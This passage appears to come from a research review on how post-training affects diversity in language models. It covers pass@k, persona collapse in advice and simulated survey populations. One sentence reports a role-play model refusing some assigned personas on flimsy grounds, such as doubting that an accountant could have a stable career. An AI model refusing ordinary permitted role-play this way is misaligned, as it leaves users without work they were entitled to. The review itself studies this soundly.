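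A comparison on algebra avoids this ceiling. The RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model with its reasoning suppressed both answered about 49% of problems correctly. Voting added 15 points for RL-Zero and 7 for Think. Karouzos and colleagues note that RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as diverse, but voting counts only final answers, not the reasoning behind them. Voting helps on problems that a model often gets wrong, as long as it gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest gains nothing. RL-Zero's mistakes were less concentrated on the same problems. It found the right answer at least once in sixteen attempts on 79% of problems, compared with 68% for Think.

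### Distinct outputs in a fixed number of samples

Someone who draws 32 samples also cares how many of them are usable. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore measure effective semantic diversity, the number of distinct valid outputs divided by the number of samples. They wrote 108 prompts that each describe an input and ask for any program that processes it. A program is valid if it runs without error on every test input and returns something. Two programs count as the same if they return identical results on all the inputs.

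Suppose models A and B each write 32 programs. Eight of A's programs run, and all eight do different things. Thirty of B's run, but they do only 15 different things. Effective diversity, the number of different working programs divided by the number written, is 25% for A and 47% for B, even though half of B's working programs are duplicates.

Real models follow this pattern. When Shypula and colleagues compared programs from base and post-trained Llama models, every kind of post-training increased effective diversity over the base model. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored about 2.5 standard deviations above SFT models. Among valid programs alone, however, models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning produced more duplicates than SFT models did. Their advantage in effective diversity came from writing many more programs that ran.

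This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning itself adds useful variety. The study counts a model trained with DPO and then reinforcement learning as a reinforcement learning model, so the comparison with SFT can include the effects of both stages. Compared directly with DPO, reinforcement learning made no clear difference on programs and brought a moderate gain on stories.

For stories, a language model judged the quality of each text and the similarity of each pair. The score for a pair is

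$$d(g,g') = V(g)\,V(g')\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{Sim}(g,g')\bigr)$$

where V is quality and Sim is similarity, both from 0 to 1. From SFT to reinforcement learning, this score rose sharply, while the same judge's diversity ratings without the quality weights fell even more sharply. The weights therefore decide the result. If quality rises from 0.5 to 0.9, their product rises from 0.25 to 0.81, and a model could lose two-thirds of its variety and still score higher. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a reader would give up for better stories.

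### Several views in one answer

Variety that was spread across a model's answers can also end up within each answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 controversial questions and 50 open-ended requests, such as how to manage time better. On the controversial questions, the base model's answers averaged 37 words and the chat model's 412.

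For each answer from the chat model, Lake and colleagues sampled five from the base model. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how fully the chat answer covered its content. Base answers with content that the chat answer lacked were mostly unhelpful. On the controversial questions, the base model usually said yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, where one answer covers the range of reasonable views.

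A reader who wants to understand a controversy may lose very little by using the chat model instead of the base model, but someone simulating a population loses more. If 80 of 100 base-model answers are yes and 20 are no, replacing them with 100 balanced essays keeps every argument but removes the 80:20 split. Semantic distance would also fall sharply because the essays are similar. A shift to balanced essays could therefore explain part of Olmo 3's 78% loss of diversity on conversations about contested values, but Karouzos and colleagues did not measure which views each answer contained.

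Prompting alone can produce some of this change. When Lake and colleagues gave the base model three example answers in its prompt, word overlap between repeated answers to the controversial questions rose from 0.17 to 0.23. The chat model's overlap was 0.36, so about a third of the increase appeared without any change to the model's weights. The comparisons of content and viewpoint use only Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and don't separate the effects of SFT from those of RLHF.

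These measures can disagree about the same model because they count different things:

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-answer diversity (Karouzos and colleagues) | Difference in meaning between correct answers | How many answers are correct |
| Effective semantic diversity (Shypula and colleagues) | Distinct valid outputs per sample drawn | More duplicates, if enough extra outputs are valid |
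| Coverage (Lake and colleagues) | Whether one chat answer contains what a base answer said | How often the model takes each side |
| Pass@k | Problems with at least one correct answer in k attempts | Different routes to the same correct answer |

Post-training that turned model A into model B would count as narrowing by the first measure and as a gain by the second. But if A kept producing new programs while B repeated itself, A would overtake B once the user drew enough samples.

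### Base models overtake at large k

A dispute about RLVR centres on the same reversal. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the starting models often overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. If training had removed only errors, the trained models would have solved at least as many problems as their starting models, however many attempts both had.

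A model with 128 attempts may reach the right number by accident, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The reversal also appeared on code, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Raising the trained model's temperature to match the base model's entropy closed only part of the gap, and adding a weak KL penalty lowered pass@128 considerably.

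They also draw a stronger conclusion, that RLVR adds no new reasoning and only makes existing solutions more frequent. On one set of competition problems, the trained model solved almost nothing that the base model couldn't. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but this test used only two problems. By contrast, a distilled model, trained on a stronger model's reasoning, beat its base model at every number of attempts.

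Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the lost solutions to problems the base model rarely solves. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that all eight answers in a group are wrong. At 5%, the chance is still 66%. GRPO gets no training signal from a group with no correct answers, while updates on easier problems can make the rare solution even less likely.

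Zhou tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, but replacing the reward with a KL penalty on problems where the base model had failed all eight attempts. Across three training runs, this gave higher accuracy than ordinary GRPO both on the first attempt and with many attempts. Ordinary GRPO lost accuracy mainly on the rarely solved problems, as Zhou had predicted.

### The price of the last gains in accuracy

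Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that this loss is unavoidable under certain assumptions. In Liu's model, a language model uses the same fixed set of solution strategies across problems, and training changes only how often it uses each one. If each strategy is the only way to solve some problem, any change that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of solving at least one problem, because making one strategy more likely makes another less likely.

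For example, one method might always solve the same 80 of 100 problems and never the other 20, while a second method solves only those 20.

| Use of the first method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56.0% | 100% |
| 99% | 79.4% | 98.5% |
| 99.9% | 79.9% | 84.5% |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 costs almost nothing. The last half a point costs 14 points of pass@256.

The base model must overtake the trained model at large k if its hardest problems can be solved only by strategies that do worse than its average. If a better strategy also solves those problems, the base model may not overtake it. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, shifting to it does no harm. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model can solve, but Liu's analysis assumes a fixed set of strategies, which rules out training that creates a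 new one. The theorem explains how a loss can occur, but it can't establish whether real training ever discovers new strategies.

### Replies to the claim that RLVR adds nothing

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling total can hide real gains. They trained a Qwen mathematics model for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. This resembles the example above and suggests that stopping early would avoid much of the loss.

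They also followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, though more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. But 256 failures don't show that the base model couldn't solve a problem. A model with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt fails all 256 about 60% of the time, so some of these problems could look newly solvable from resampling alone.

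Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. GRPO would learn nothing from such groups, but this method makes each wrong answer less likely by giving it a reward of −1. Because each update used only wrong answers, the gain may have come from rare correct solutions that the base model could already produce, which became more likely as common mistakes became less likely. That would be a real improvement, but it wouldn't refute Yue and colleagues' claim about where the solutions come from.

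Chen and colleagues concentrate training on problems with no observed success, whereas Zhou shields such problems from the reward. Both approaches beat ordinary training at large k, perhaps because each limits the damage to rarely solved problems. Chen and colleagues' final method, which gives most weight to those problems, matched the base model's pass@256 on OlympiadBench at 78.5% and raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. Their method clearly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on only one of four benchmarks, the competition set AIME 2025.

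Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they found problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied GRPO. Averaged over five starting models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, expands what it can solve, so this result supports the combination of methods but provides little evidence about reinforcement learning alone.

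Other researchers argue that RLVR can lead a model to new solutions if it trains long enough on unfamiliar tasks. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, describes this view, and Cai and colleagues cite work on prolonged, carefully controlled training that supports it. But longer training on the same problems reduced pass@256 in Chen and colleagues' experiment, so time alone isn't enough. The choice of tasks may matter more. The survey concludes that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a model on tasks where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the edge of its ability.

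There is good evidence that ordinary RLVR can lose correct solutions, at least for models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on standard problem sets, so removing errors can't account for the whole fall in diversity. The claim that RLVR can't teach anything new has much weaker support, because no finite number of failures proves that the base model lacked a solution. The practical effect also depends on the user. A programmer who can run 256 candidates through a set of tests loses solutions, while someone who reads one answer mostly benefits from the training.

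### Advice that varies with the situation

Personal advice can't be checked against a correct answer, and a wider mix of responses can be worse. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) sorts advice into five types. A Healer comforts and a Stoic challenges, and both help people make their own decisions. An Enabler comforts without helping people decide for themselves, a Doomer is harsh and offers no way forward, and a Technician gives neutral, practical help.

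On 1,280 situations from Reddit, Healer replies made up 46% of the human replies that the community favoured. For GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the share was between 91% and nearly 100%. Kumar and colleagues call this persona collapse, although nobody had assigned the models a persona. Their study measures whether a model changes its approach to suit the situation, which is a different ability from playing an assigned character.

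They then tested the Olmo 3 checkpoints on 1,652 situations:

| Checkpoint | Healer replies |
|---|---|
| Base | 26.9% |
| After SFT | 70.2% |
| After DPO | 78.2% |
| Final Instruct model, after reinforcement learning | 74.0% |

SFT accounts for most of the shift, and the share fell slightly during reinforcement learning. Agreement between the checkpoints' approach and that of the human reply stayed below 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the base model's variety that post-training removed was therefore unrelated to what people had chosen to say in each situation.

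Training the Instruct model to imitate the human replies restored the variety. The effective number of types, which is 5 when a model uses all of them equally, rose from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, compared with 4.08 for the human replies. Agreement with the human approach rose to about 0.21. But when the human reply was Stoic, 57 to 68% of the imitations were Doomer. In a blinded study, 178 people with experience giving advice ranked replies by what the person asking would want now and by what would help in the longer term. By both criteria, they ranked each imitation model above Instruct only about a quarter of the time. They also rated the imitations as less truthful and more harmful.

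Kumar and colleagues propose a fix that separates choosing an approach from writing the reply. Instruct first writes six replies to each situation, three of them guided by a rationale that a model reconstructed from the human reply. SFT then trains it on the reply whose approach is closest to that of the human reply. Finally, GRPO rewards new replies for their quality, as rated by another language model that isn't shown the human reply.

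The final stage, GRPO, increased useful variety. The share of replies with a suitable approach rose from 32.6% after SFT to 40.7% after GRPO. In situations that called for a challenge, the share of replies that challenged constructively rose from 39.5% to 51.0%. Applying the same GRPO, with the same reward, directly to Instruct produced only 28.6%. This difference suggests that reinforcement learning could build on constructive challenges once SFT had made them common enough to appear among the samples.

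Human raters were less enthusiastic about the repaired model than the model judges were. In a second study, 159 people ranked it above Instruct 56% of the time for expected longer-term help and about half the time for immediate appeal. They also rated its advice 0.21 points more harmful on a seven-point scale, although the model judges had predicted less harm. The raters were judging advice about other people's problems, and neither study followed anyone who took the advice.

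## Role-play models tested as simulated populations

The models in the advice study had no assigned personas. Xiao and colleagues assigned 1,144 personas to each of their models and used three tasks to test whether the simulated people differ from one another as real people do. The first version of their paper, from April 2026, covered ten models and concluded that reinforcement learning makes a role-play model more random and less faithful to its personas. The revised version covers eight models and omits that conclusion, along with MiniMax-M2, one of the two models it was based on.

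### Personas and tasks

Each persona has 26 attributes, ranging from age, country and social class to hobbies, medical history and criminal record. Xiao and colleagues sampled 2,000 combinations and removed 856 that were incomplete or inconsistent. Every prompt begins with the persona's description.

The first task is the Big Five Inventory, a personality test with 44 statements such as "is talkative", each rated from 1 to 5. It measures five traits, including extraversion and agreeableness. The persona descriptions already give levels for these traits, so the test mostly checks whether a model acts on information in the prompt. For comparison, Xiao and colleagues used the answers of 2,058 people in the United States.

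In the second task, the model reads 131 moral dilemmas and rates which of two judgments it favours, again from 1 to 5. In the third, it writes the self-introduction three times for each persona. Neither of these tasks has a human reference.

### Measures of a simulated population

A persona's 44 answers can serve as the coordinates of a point, so the simulated population is a cloud of 1,144 points in 44 dimensions. Three of the measures below describe the shape of this cloud, two compare it with the traits in the prompts, and the last uses the repeated self-introductions.

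| Measure | What it computes | High value | Low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of human respondents with at least one persona nearby | Personas reach most human answer profiles | Personas miss most of them |
| Hopkins statistic | Gaps around random points compared with gaps around personas | Near 1: tight clusters | Near 0: a regular grid (0.5 is random scatter) |
| Local intrinsic dimension | How fast the number of neighbours grows with distance | Answers vary in many independent ways | Answers vary along a few lines |
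| Fidelity, ρ | Rank correlation between assigned trait levels and test scores | Personas score in the assigned order | Scores are unrelated to the assignment |
| Cohen's d | Gap between personas assigned high and low levels, in standard deviations within a group | The groups are far apart | The groups overlap |
| Intra-class correlation | Share of variation that comes from differences between personas | The persona determines the text | Sampling noise determines it |

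Coverage counts a persona as "nearby" if it is no further from a human respondent than that respondent's fifth-nearest fellow respondent. A respondent is therefore missed when their five nearest neighbours in the pooled sample are all human. If personas and humans came from the same distribution, with 2,057 other humans and 1,144 personas, the probability of this would be about (2,057/3,201)⁵, or 11%. The realistic maximum is therefore about 0.89, even for a perfect simulation. Qwen3-4B, the best model in the April version, reached 0.80.

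A low score could also result from a mismatch between the personas and the reference group. The personas come from several countries and have sampled combinations of traits, while the reference group is American, so a model could play every persona perfectly and still miss many of the American profiles.

The local intrinsic dimension at a point x is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}_k(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

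where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour. If the points lie along a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours and the dimension is about 1. On a flat surface the number quadruples, and the dimension is about 2. Xiao and colleagues call this measure complexity, and the human sample scores 14.4. But noise also raises it, because random answers vary independently in every direction.

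Xiao and colleagues compare the models' Cohen's d values with a threshold of 2, which personality researchers consider very large but which is too low for groups defined by the trait itself. If a trait follows a bell curve, people in the top third differ from people in the bottom third by a d of about 4.1. Seven of the ten models in the April version had values between 6.7 and 15.7, so they exaggerated the differences even by this standard.

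### The MiniMax comparison

The claim about reinforcement learning rested mainly on two models from the Chinese company MiniMax: MiniMax-M2, a general-purpose model, and MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model for the company's companion apps. The April version labelled MiniMax-M2 as the base model and MiniMax-M2-Her as the result of reinforcement learning, and concluded that this training "trades instruction-following for stochastic diversity".

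The table gives the April results on the personality test, along with the scores expected if every answer were an independent random number from 1 to 5. The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ² for the eigenvalues λ of the answers' covariance matrix, estimates the number of independent directions in which the answers vary. The effective number of answer options is 5 when a population uses all five ratings equally and 1 when everyone gives the same rating.

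| Measure | Humans | MiniMax-M2 | MiniMax-M2-Her | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.06 | Near 0 |
| Hopkins statistic | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.50 | About 0.5 |
| Local intrinsic dimension | 14.4 | 6.5 | 22.3 | High |
| Participation ratio | 11.2 | 6.6 | 40.6 | About 42 |
| Effective answer options | 3.69 | 3.66 | 4.49 | 5 |
| Fidelity, ρ | – | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Cohen's d | – | 15.7 | 1.1 | 0 |

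MiniMax-M2-Her scores close to random answering on most of these measures, most clearly on the participation ratio. People who call themselves talkative usually deny being quiet, and because of correlations like this, their answers to the 44 items vary along only about 11 independent directions. MiniMax-M2-Her's answers are barely correlated across items. They are not completely random, since ρ is 0.41 and personas assigned a high level of a trait still scored higher on average than those assigned a low level.

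The self-introductions support the same conclusion. The share of sampling noise rose from 65% for MiniMax-M2 to 83% for MiniMax-M2-Her, so it was already more than half in the older model's introductions.

One further result in the April version is probably an artefact. Xiao and colleagues report that MiniMax-M2-Her's introductions for the same persona resemble one another less than they resemble introductions for other personas, with a similarity ratio of 0.75. Independent samples wouldn't show this pattern except by chance, because samples for the same persona share the persona as well as everything that samples for different personas share. The likely reason is that the researchers averaged each persona's three embeddings before comparing personas, which removes noise and so raises the measured similarity between different personas. Correcting for this gives a ratio of about 1.2, still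 the lowest of the nine models with this measurement.

The April description of MiniMax-M2-Her as following personas poorly and varying a lot at random holds up well, but the attribution of this behaviour to reinforcement learning does not. *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, MiniMax's own account of the model, describes two phases of training. In the first, the company generated a large set of synthetic conversations. Several specialised models played characters and users, a reward model chose among candidate turns, and another model regularly rewrote the results to fix errors. MiniMax deliberately varied this data by sampling evenly across kinds of character and pairing models with different writing styles.

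The second phase was RLHF. Annotators chatted with the deployed model inside the product, and MiniMax filtered their reactions and trained on the filtered set. The company reports that in role-play this training overfits quickly, often by the second pass through the data, and tends to narrow a model's outputs to a few safe patterns. It therefore monitored output entropy and stopped training when entropy dropped significantly.

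If that account is accurate, reinforcement learning tended to reduce diversity, and the synthetic conversations are a more likely source of the extra variation. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two models differ in both phases. They may also have started from different checkpoints, since MiniMax does not name the one it used for MiniMax-M2-Her.

MiniMax-M2 is not a base model either. The machine-learning researcher Raschka writes in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that MiniMax trained it on programming tasks in which the model inspects code, runs commands and earns concrete rewards. Any comparison of these two models is therefore between two products that were post-trained differently.

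The test may also suit MiniMax-M2 better than MiniMax-M2-Her. When asked for an introduction, MiniMax-M2-Her often responded with stage directions, and its introductions averaged 1.3 paragraphs, against 7.0 for MiniMax-M2. MiniMax-M2-Her ranked first overall on MiniMax's own benchmark, which tests for errors such as breaking character during 100-turn conversations. A developer's benchmark is weak evidence that its own model is the best, but a model could plausibly stay in character in a long story and still fill in a questionnaire almost at random. Different default sampling settings might also contribute to the difference between the two models' results.

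### From Qwen3-32B to HER-32B

The other evidence on reinforcement learning comes from three models with 32 billion parameters. The April version presents them as successive stages: Qwen3-32B as the base, CoSER-Qwen-32B after supervised fine-tuning on dialogues from novels, and HER-32B after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Measure (April version) | Qwen3-32B | CoSER-Qwen-32B | HER-32B |
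|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Local intrinsic dimension | 5.1 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Fidelity, ρ | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's d | 13.7 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| Persona's share of variation in introductions | 34% | 23% | 22% |
| Assigned attributes mentioned in introductions | 69% | 41% | 65% |

On these figures, each stage reached fewer human profiles but exaggerated the personas less, and Xiao and colleagues wrote that more training brought less caricature. In the revised version, HER-32B's coverage is 0.38 and its polarisation (d) is 11.0. Coverage still falls at the last stage, by more than before, but polarisation now rises from 9.6 instead of falling to 6.7.

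The two values of d for HER-32B differ by 4.3, which is more than the gap between HER-32B and CoSER-Qwen-32B in either version of the paper. With a difference this large between versions, d can't show whether the last stage increased or reduced caricature. The steady fall in coverage is only slightly better evidence, because three unrelated numbers have a one in six chance of being in descending order.

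The models are also not successive stages of one training run. Qwen3-32B is a finished chat model, and its developers have published no base model of that size (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026, *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*). The revised version describes CoSER-Qwen-32B as Xiao and colleagues' own approximation of the middle stage, so HER-32B's developers did not train their model from it.

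Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HER*, started with the same collection of dialogues, CoSER, but had a stronger model rewrite it. That model added a hidden plan before each turn, expanded the characters' inner thoughts, and revised their actions and speech to match. It also corrected the character descriptions against the novels. Du and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on this material before applying reinforcement learning.

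During that last stage, the model wrote a response to each scene, and a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model wrote another. A reward model compared the two and gave +1 if the first was better, −1 if it was worse and 0 for a tie. Comparing HER-32B with this frozen copy would therefore isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, whereas a comparison with CoSER-Qwen-32B also includes the effects of the rewritten dialogues, the hidden plans and the corrected descriptions.

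In their introductions, CoSER-Qwen-32B mentioned 41% of the assigned attributes and HER-32B mentioned 65%, nearly as many as Qwen3-32B. Reinforcement learning might explain HER-32B's higher rate, but so might fine-tuning on fuller character descriptions. Almost all of the drop in the persona's share of variation occurred between Qwen3-32B and CoSER-Qwen-32B, a step that involved no reinforcement learning.

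A smaller pair of models gives cleaner evidence about supervised fine-tuning. CoSER-Llama-8B has the same architecture as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and was trained on the same kind of literary dialogue, again without reinforcement learning. Its coverage was 0.16, compared with 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its fidelity was 0.80, compared with 0.92. It chose the middle rating for 84% of its answers on the personality test. Training on fictional characters can produce severe persona collapse by itself, at least on a questionnaire that looks nothing like the training data.

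### Results that reverse between tasks

CoSER-Llama-8B's effective number of answer options was the lowest of the ten models on the personality test (1.36) and the highest on the moral dilemmas (4.27). Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on the personality test, but all 1,144 of its personas gave the same rating on 17 of the 131 dilemmas. HER-32B gave the middle rating to 89% of the dilemmas.

Part of this agreement may come from the instructions, which tell the model to judge each dilemma as an impartial outside observer and so give it some reason to set the persona's background aside. Without human answers to the same dilemmas, it is hard to say how much the models' answers should have varied.

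The moral judgments provide little evidence for the April version's further claim that the remaining variation follows demographic stereotypes. Political ideology explained 0.5% of the variance or less in eight of the ten models. With four political groups and 1,144 personas, chance alone would produce about 0.3%. MiniMax-M2 had the highest figure, 1.4%, and all the demographic attributes that Xiao and colleagues tested explained only 2.1% of its variance. Most of these models seem to have ignored the personas' demographics when judging dilemmas, rather than stereotyping them.

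The models' free-text introductions also left out some assigned attributes. Averaged over the ten models, they mentioned gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but age only 33% and social class 25%. These counts rely on keywords, so they miss class when an introduction conveys it through a job or a neighbourhood. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the largest share of attributes, 73%, but 29% of its introductions opened with the heading "A Proper Introduction". HER-32B rarely repeated an opening but refused some personas. It refused one on the grounds that an accountant must have had some education, and that high neuroticism with low agreeableness might not suit a stable accounting career.

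### Fidelity and exaggeration

The most consistent pattern in the April data is a link between fidelity and polarisation. Every model with ρ above 0.9 had a d above 6. Xiao and colleagues explain that the easiest way to keep "high" personas above "low" ones is to push them to opposite extremes. Fidelity is a rank correlation, so exaggeration doesn't lower it as long as the order is right.

The exaggeration also reflects too little variation among personas assigned the same trait level. Trait scores run from 1 to 5, so two groups can differ by at most 4 points. Even at that maximum, a d of 15.7 requires a standard deviation of only about 0.25 points within each group. MiniMax-M2's extraverts must therefore have had nearly the same extraversion scores, whatever their age, job or history.

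The April version's coverage figures contradict its stronger claim that the models with the highest fidelity produce the most collapsed populations. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a fidelity of 0.95 and the second-best coverage, 0.71, while MiniMax-M2-Her had the lowest fidelity and the lowest coverage. High fidelity was associated with exaggerated differences between groups, not with a narrower range of human profiles.

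Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured the same exaggeration against real individuals. They built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from one European Social Survey participant's country, nine facts about their circumstances and 21 personal values. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to answer 15 attitude questions as that person. Because each synthetic respondent shared these attributes with a real participant, the researchers could compare how strongly the attributes predicted human and synthetic answers.

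The table splits the variance of the answers as in the example of the shy and outgoing personas, with the total human variance set to 1.

| Respondents | Predicted by the persona | Not predicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

The persona description predicted 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the synthetic answers as in the human ones. The models mostly gave the answer typical of people who fit the description. Their answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average for people with the same attributes, while the real respondents' answers correlated with that average at 0.44. The models' answers correlated at 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the particular person behind each persona.

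If a description predicts only 19% of the variation among real people, an ideal simulated population needs a lot of variation that the description does not explain. The steady model in the earlier example would be a poor simulator here because it always gives one answer per persona. A large share of sampling noise is not a fault in itself, so judging MiniMax-M2-Her's 83% would require a comparable human figure.

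But the variation also has to be correlated across questions. Someone who trusts strangers more than their profile suggests will probably also think that people are helpful. Across the 15 questions, human answers had a participation ratio of 9.7, while the two models had 5.0 and 5.3, so the models' answers followed fewer independent patterns. On the personality test, MiniMax-M2-Her erred in the opposite direction, with a ratio of 40.6 against 11.2 for humans. Its answers varied a lot, but they had little of the correlation found in human answers.

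Asking GPT-5-mini the same question repeatedly reproduces little of the human variation that personas leave unexplained. Suchecki and Florès asked it the same questions three times for each of 1,000 personas, and the variation between runs was only 12% of that unexplained human variation. They also removed the three most influential attributes for each question, which cut the variation explained by the persona by about half. The model then relied more heavily on a few of the remaining attributes. They cite work on RLHF and diversity as a plausible explanation, but say that it does not establish the cause of their results.

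Newer models have similar trouble. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) gave 640 Korean personas eight two-option policy questions and compared the answers with national surveys. The main model was GPT-6-sol, and the other five included Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1. All the GPT-6-sol personas gave the same answer to a question about work and family, on which 61% of Koreans agree. Averaged over demographic groups, its answers were 29 percentage points from the survey.

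The personas often reversed real group differences instead of exaggerating them. Where the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, GPT-6-sol's personas matched the direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. None of the six models matched it more than half the time. When Jang and colleagues used one survey's original questionnaire, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked an identical pair of options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real respondents from the same group.

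Differences in the prompts explain much of the apparent conflict between this result and a fidelity of 0.95. Xiao and colleagues tell the model that a persona is highly extraverted and then test extraversion. Suchecki and Florès supply 21 personal values, and the one closest in meaning to the question tends to dominate the answer. Jang and colleagues supply demographics and a life story, from which the model has to infer an opinion. Models overstate the answer when the prompt practically contains it, but tend to give different personas the same answer when it doesn't.

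Debate did not make the personas more distinct. Jang and colleagues put six personas at a time through a three-round debate. On six of seven questions, the groups ended with similar splits of opinion whether all six had started on one side, all six on the other, or three on each. In five of the six models, the final split was nearly the same when the personas couldn't see one another's arguments. Restating a persona's starting position in a single line sharply reduced how often it changed position.

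### Comparisons with base models

None of these population studies includes a base model, which Xiao and colleagues list as a limitation of their own study. The failures could therefore come from any stage of training. Two other studies compare base and instruction-tuned models on survey questions, but neither separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of earlier training stages.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested how well 45 models predict the way a group of people divides over a question. They combined 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas, economic games and opinion surveys from more than 130 countries. The score rests on the total variation distance (TVD), the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into another:

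$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(\text{human},\text{model})}{\mathrm{TVD}(\text{human},\text{uniform})}\right)$$

A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting an even split across all the options scores 0. Hu and colleagues replace the denominator with its average over the dataset to avoid dividing by zero when people's answers are evenly split.

Suppose that average is 0.2 and a model always puts everyone on the more popular side of a two-option question. The model scores higher the more people agree. If they split 90:10, its distance is 0.1 and it scores 50. If they split 55:45, its distance is 0.45 and it scores −125.

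Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved models' predictions on questions where people mostly agree and worsened them where people are divided. They attribute this to two opposing effects. Tuned models follow instructions better, which improves their predictions, but those predictions also have less entropy, which makes them worse.

Larger models scored higher overall. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 and the instruction-tuned version scored 27.6. For OLMo 2, the base version did better at 7 and 13 billion parameters, but at 32 billion the base model scored 15.9 and the checkpoint after DPO scored 19.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score of the 45 models, 40.8, though much stronger models have come out since.

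Hu and colleagues used different methods for the two kinds of model they compared. They measured the probabilities base models assigned to the answer letters, but asked instruction-tuned models to state percentages, because this consistently scored better than using those models' probabilities. A tuned model can therefore describe how a public is divided more accurately than its own answer probabilities reproduce that division. Asking for an estimate may work better than sampling hundreds of personas when only the overall split is needed, but it gives no evidence that the model could play those people one by one.

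Weeber and colleagues had models answer four surveys without any persona. In each survey, respondents rate short descriptions of invented people, such as applicants for a flat, with details like gender and occupation varied at random. About 500 people answered each survey, and eleven models from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families gave 200 answers to every description.

In the flat survey, human respondents rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men on a five-point scale, and trans men 0.20 points lower. The base version of Llama 70B came close, rating them 0.18 and 0.21 points lower. The instruction-tuned version rated both groups 0.05 points higher than men. Weeber and colleagues suggest that post-training taught the models to react favourably when a description names a marginalised group.

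Someone simulating landlords with the tuned model would miss the discrimination found in a survey of real people. Not every pair follows this pattern. Base Mistral 7B already favoured trans applicants, and base Llama 8B responded to almost none of the details.

Base models also gave far more invalid answers, either writing something other than a rating or listing several ratings. Their results are therefore based on fewer answers, which may not be representative. Giving base models a personality test with 1,144 personas would raise the same problem, but reading the probabilities of the five ratings, as Hu and colleagues did with answer letters, would avoid most of it.

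Weeber and colleagues recommend repeating their comparison on the checkpoints of a fully open model such as OLMo. They could not use one themselves because three of their surveys are in German. The personality test exists in English, so researchers could run it on Olmo 3 after each training stage, collecting several answers per persona to separate persona differences from noise.

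## Training experiments that measure persona-following

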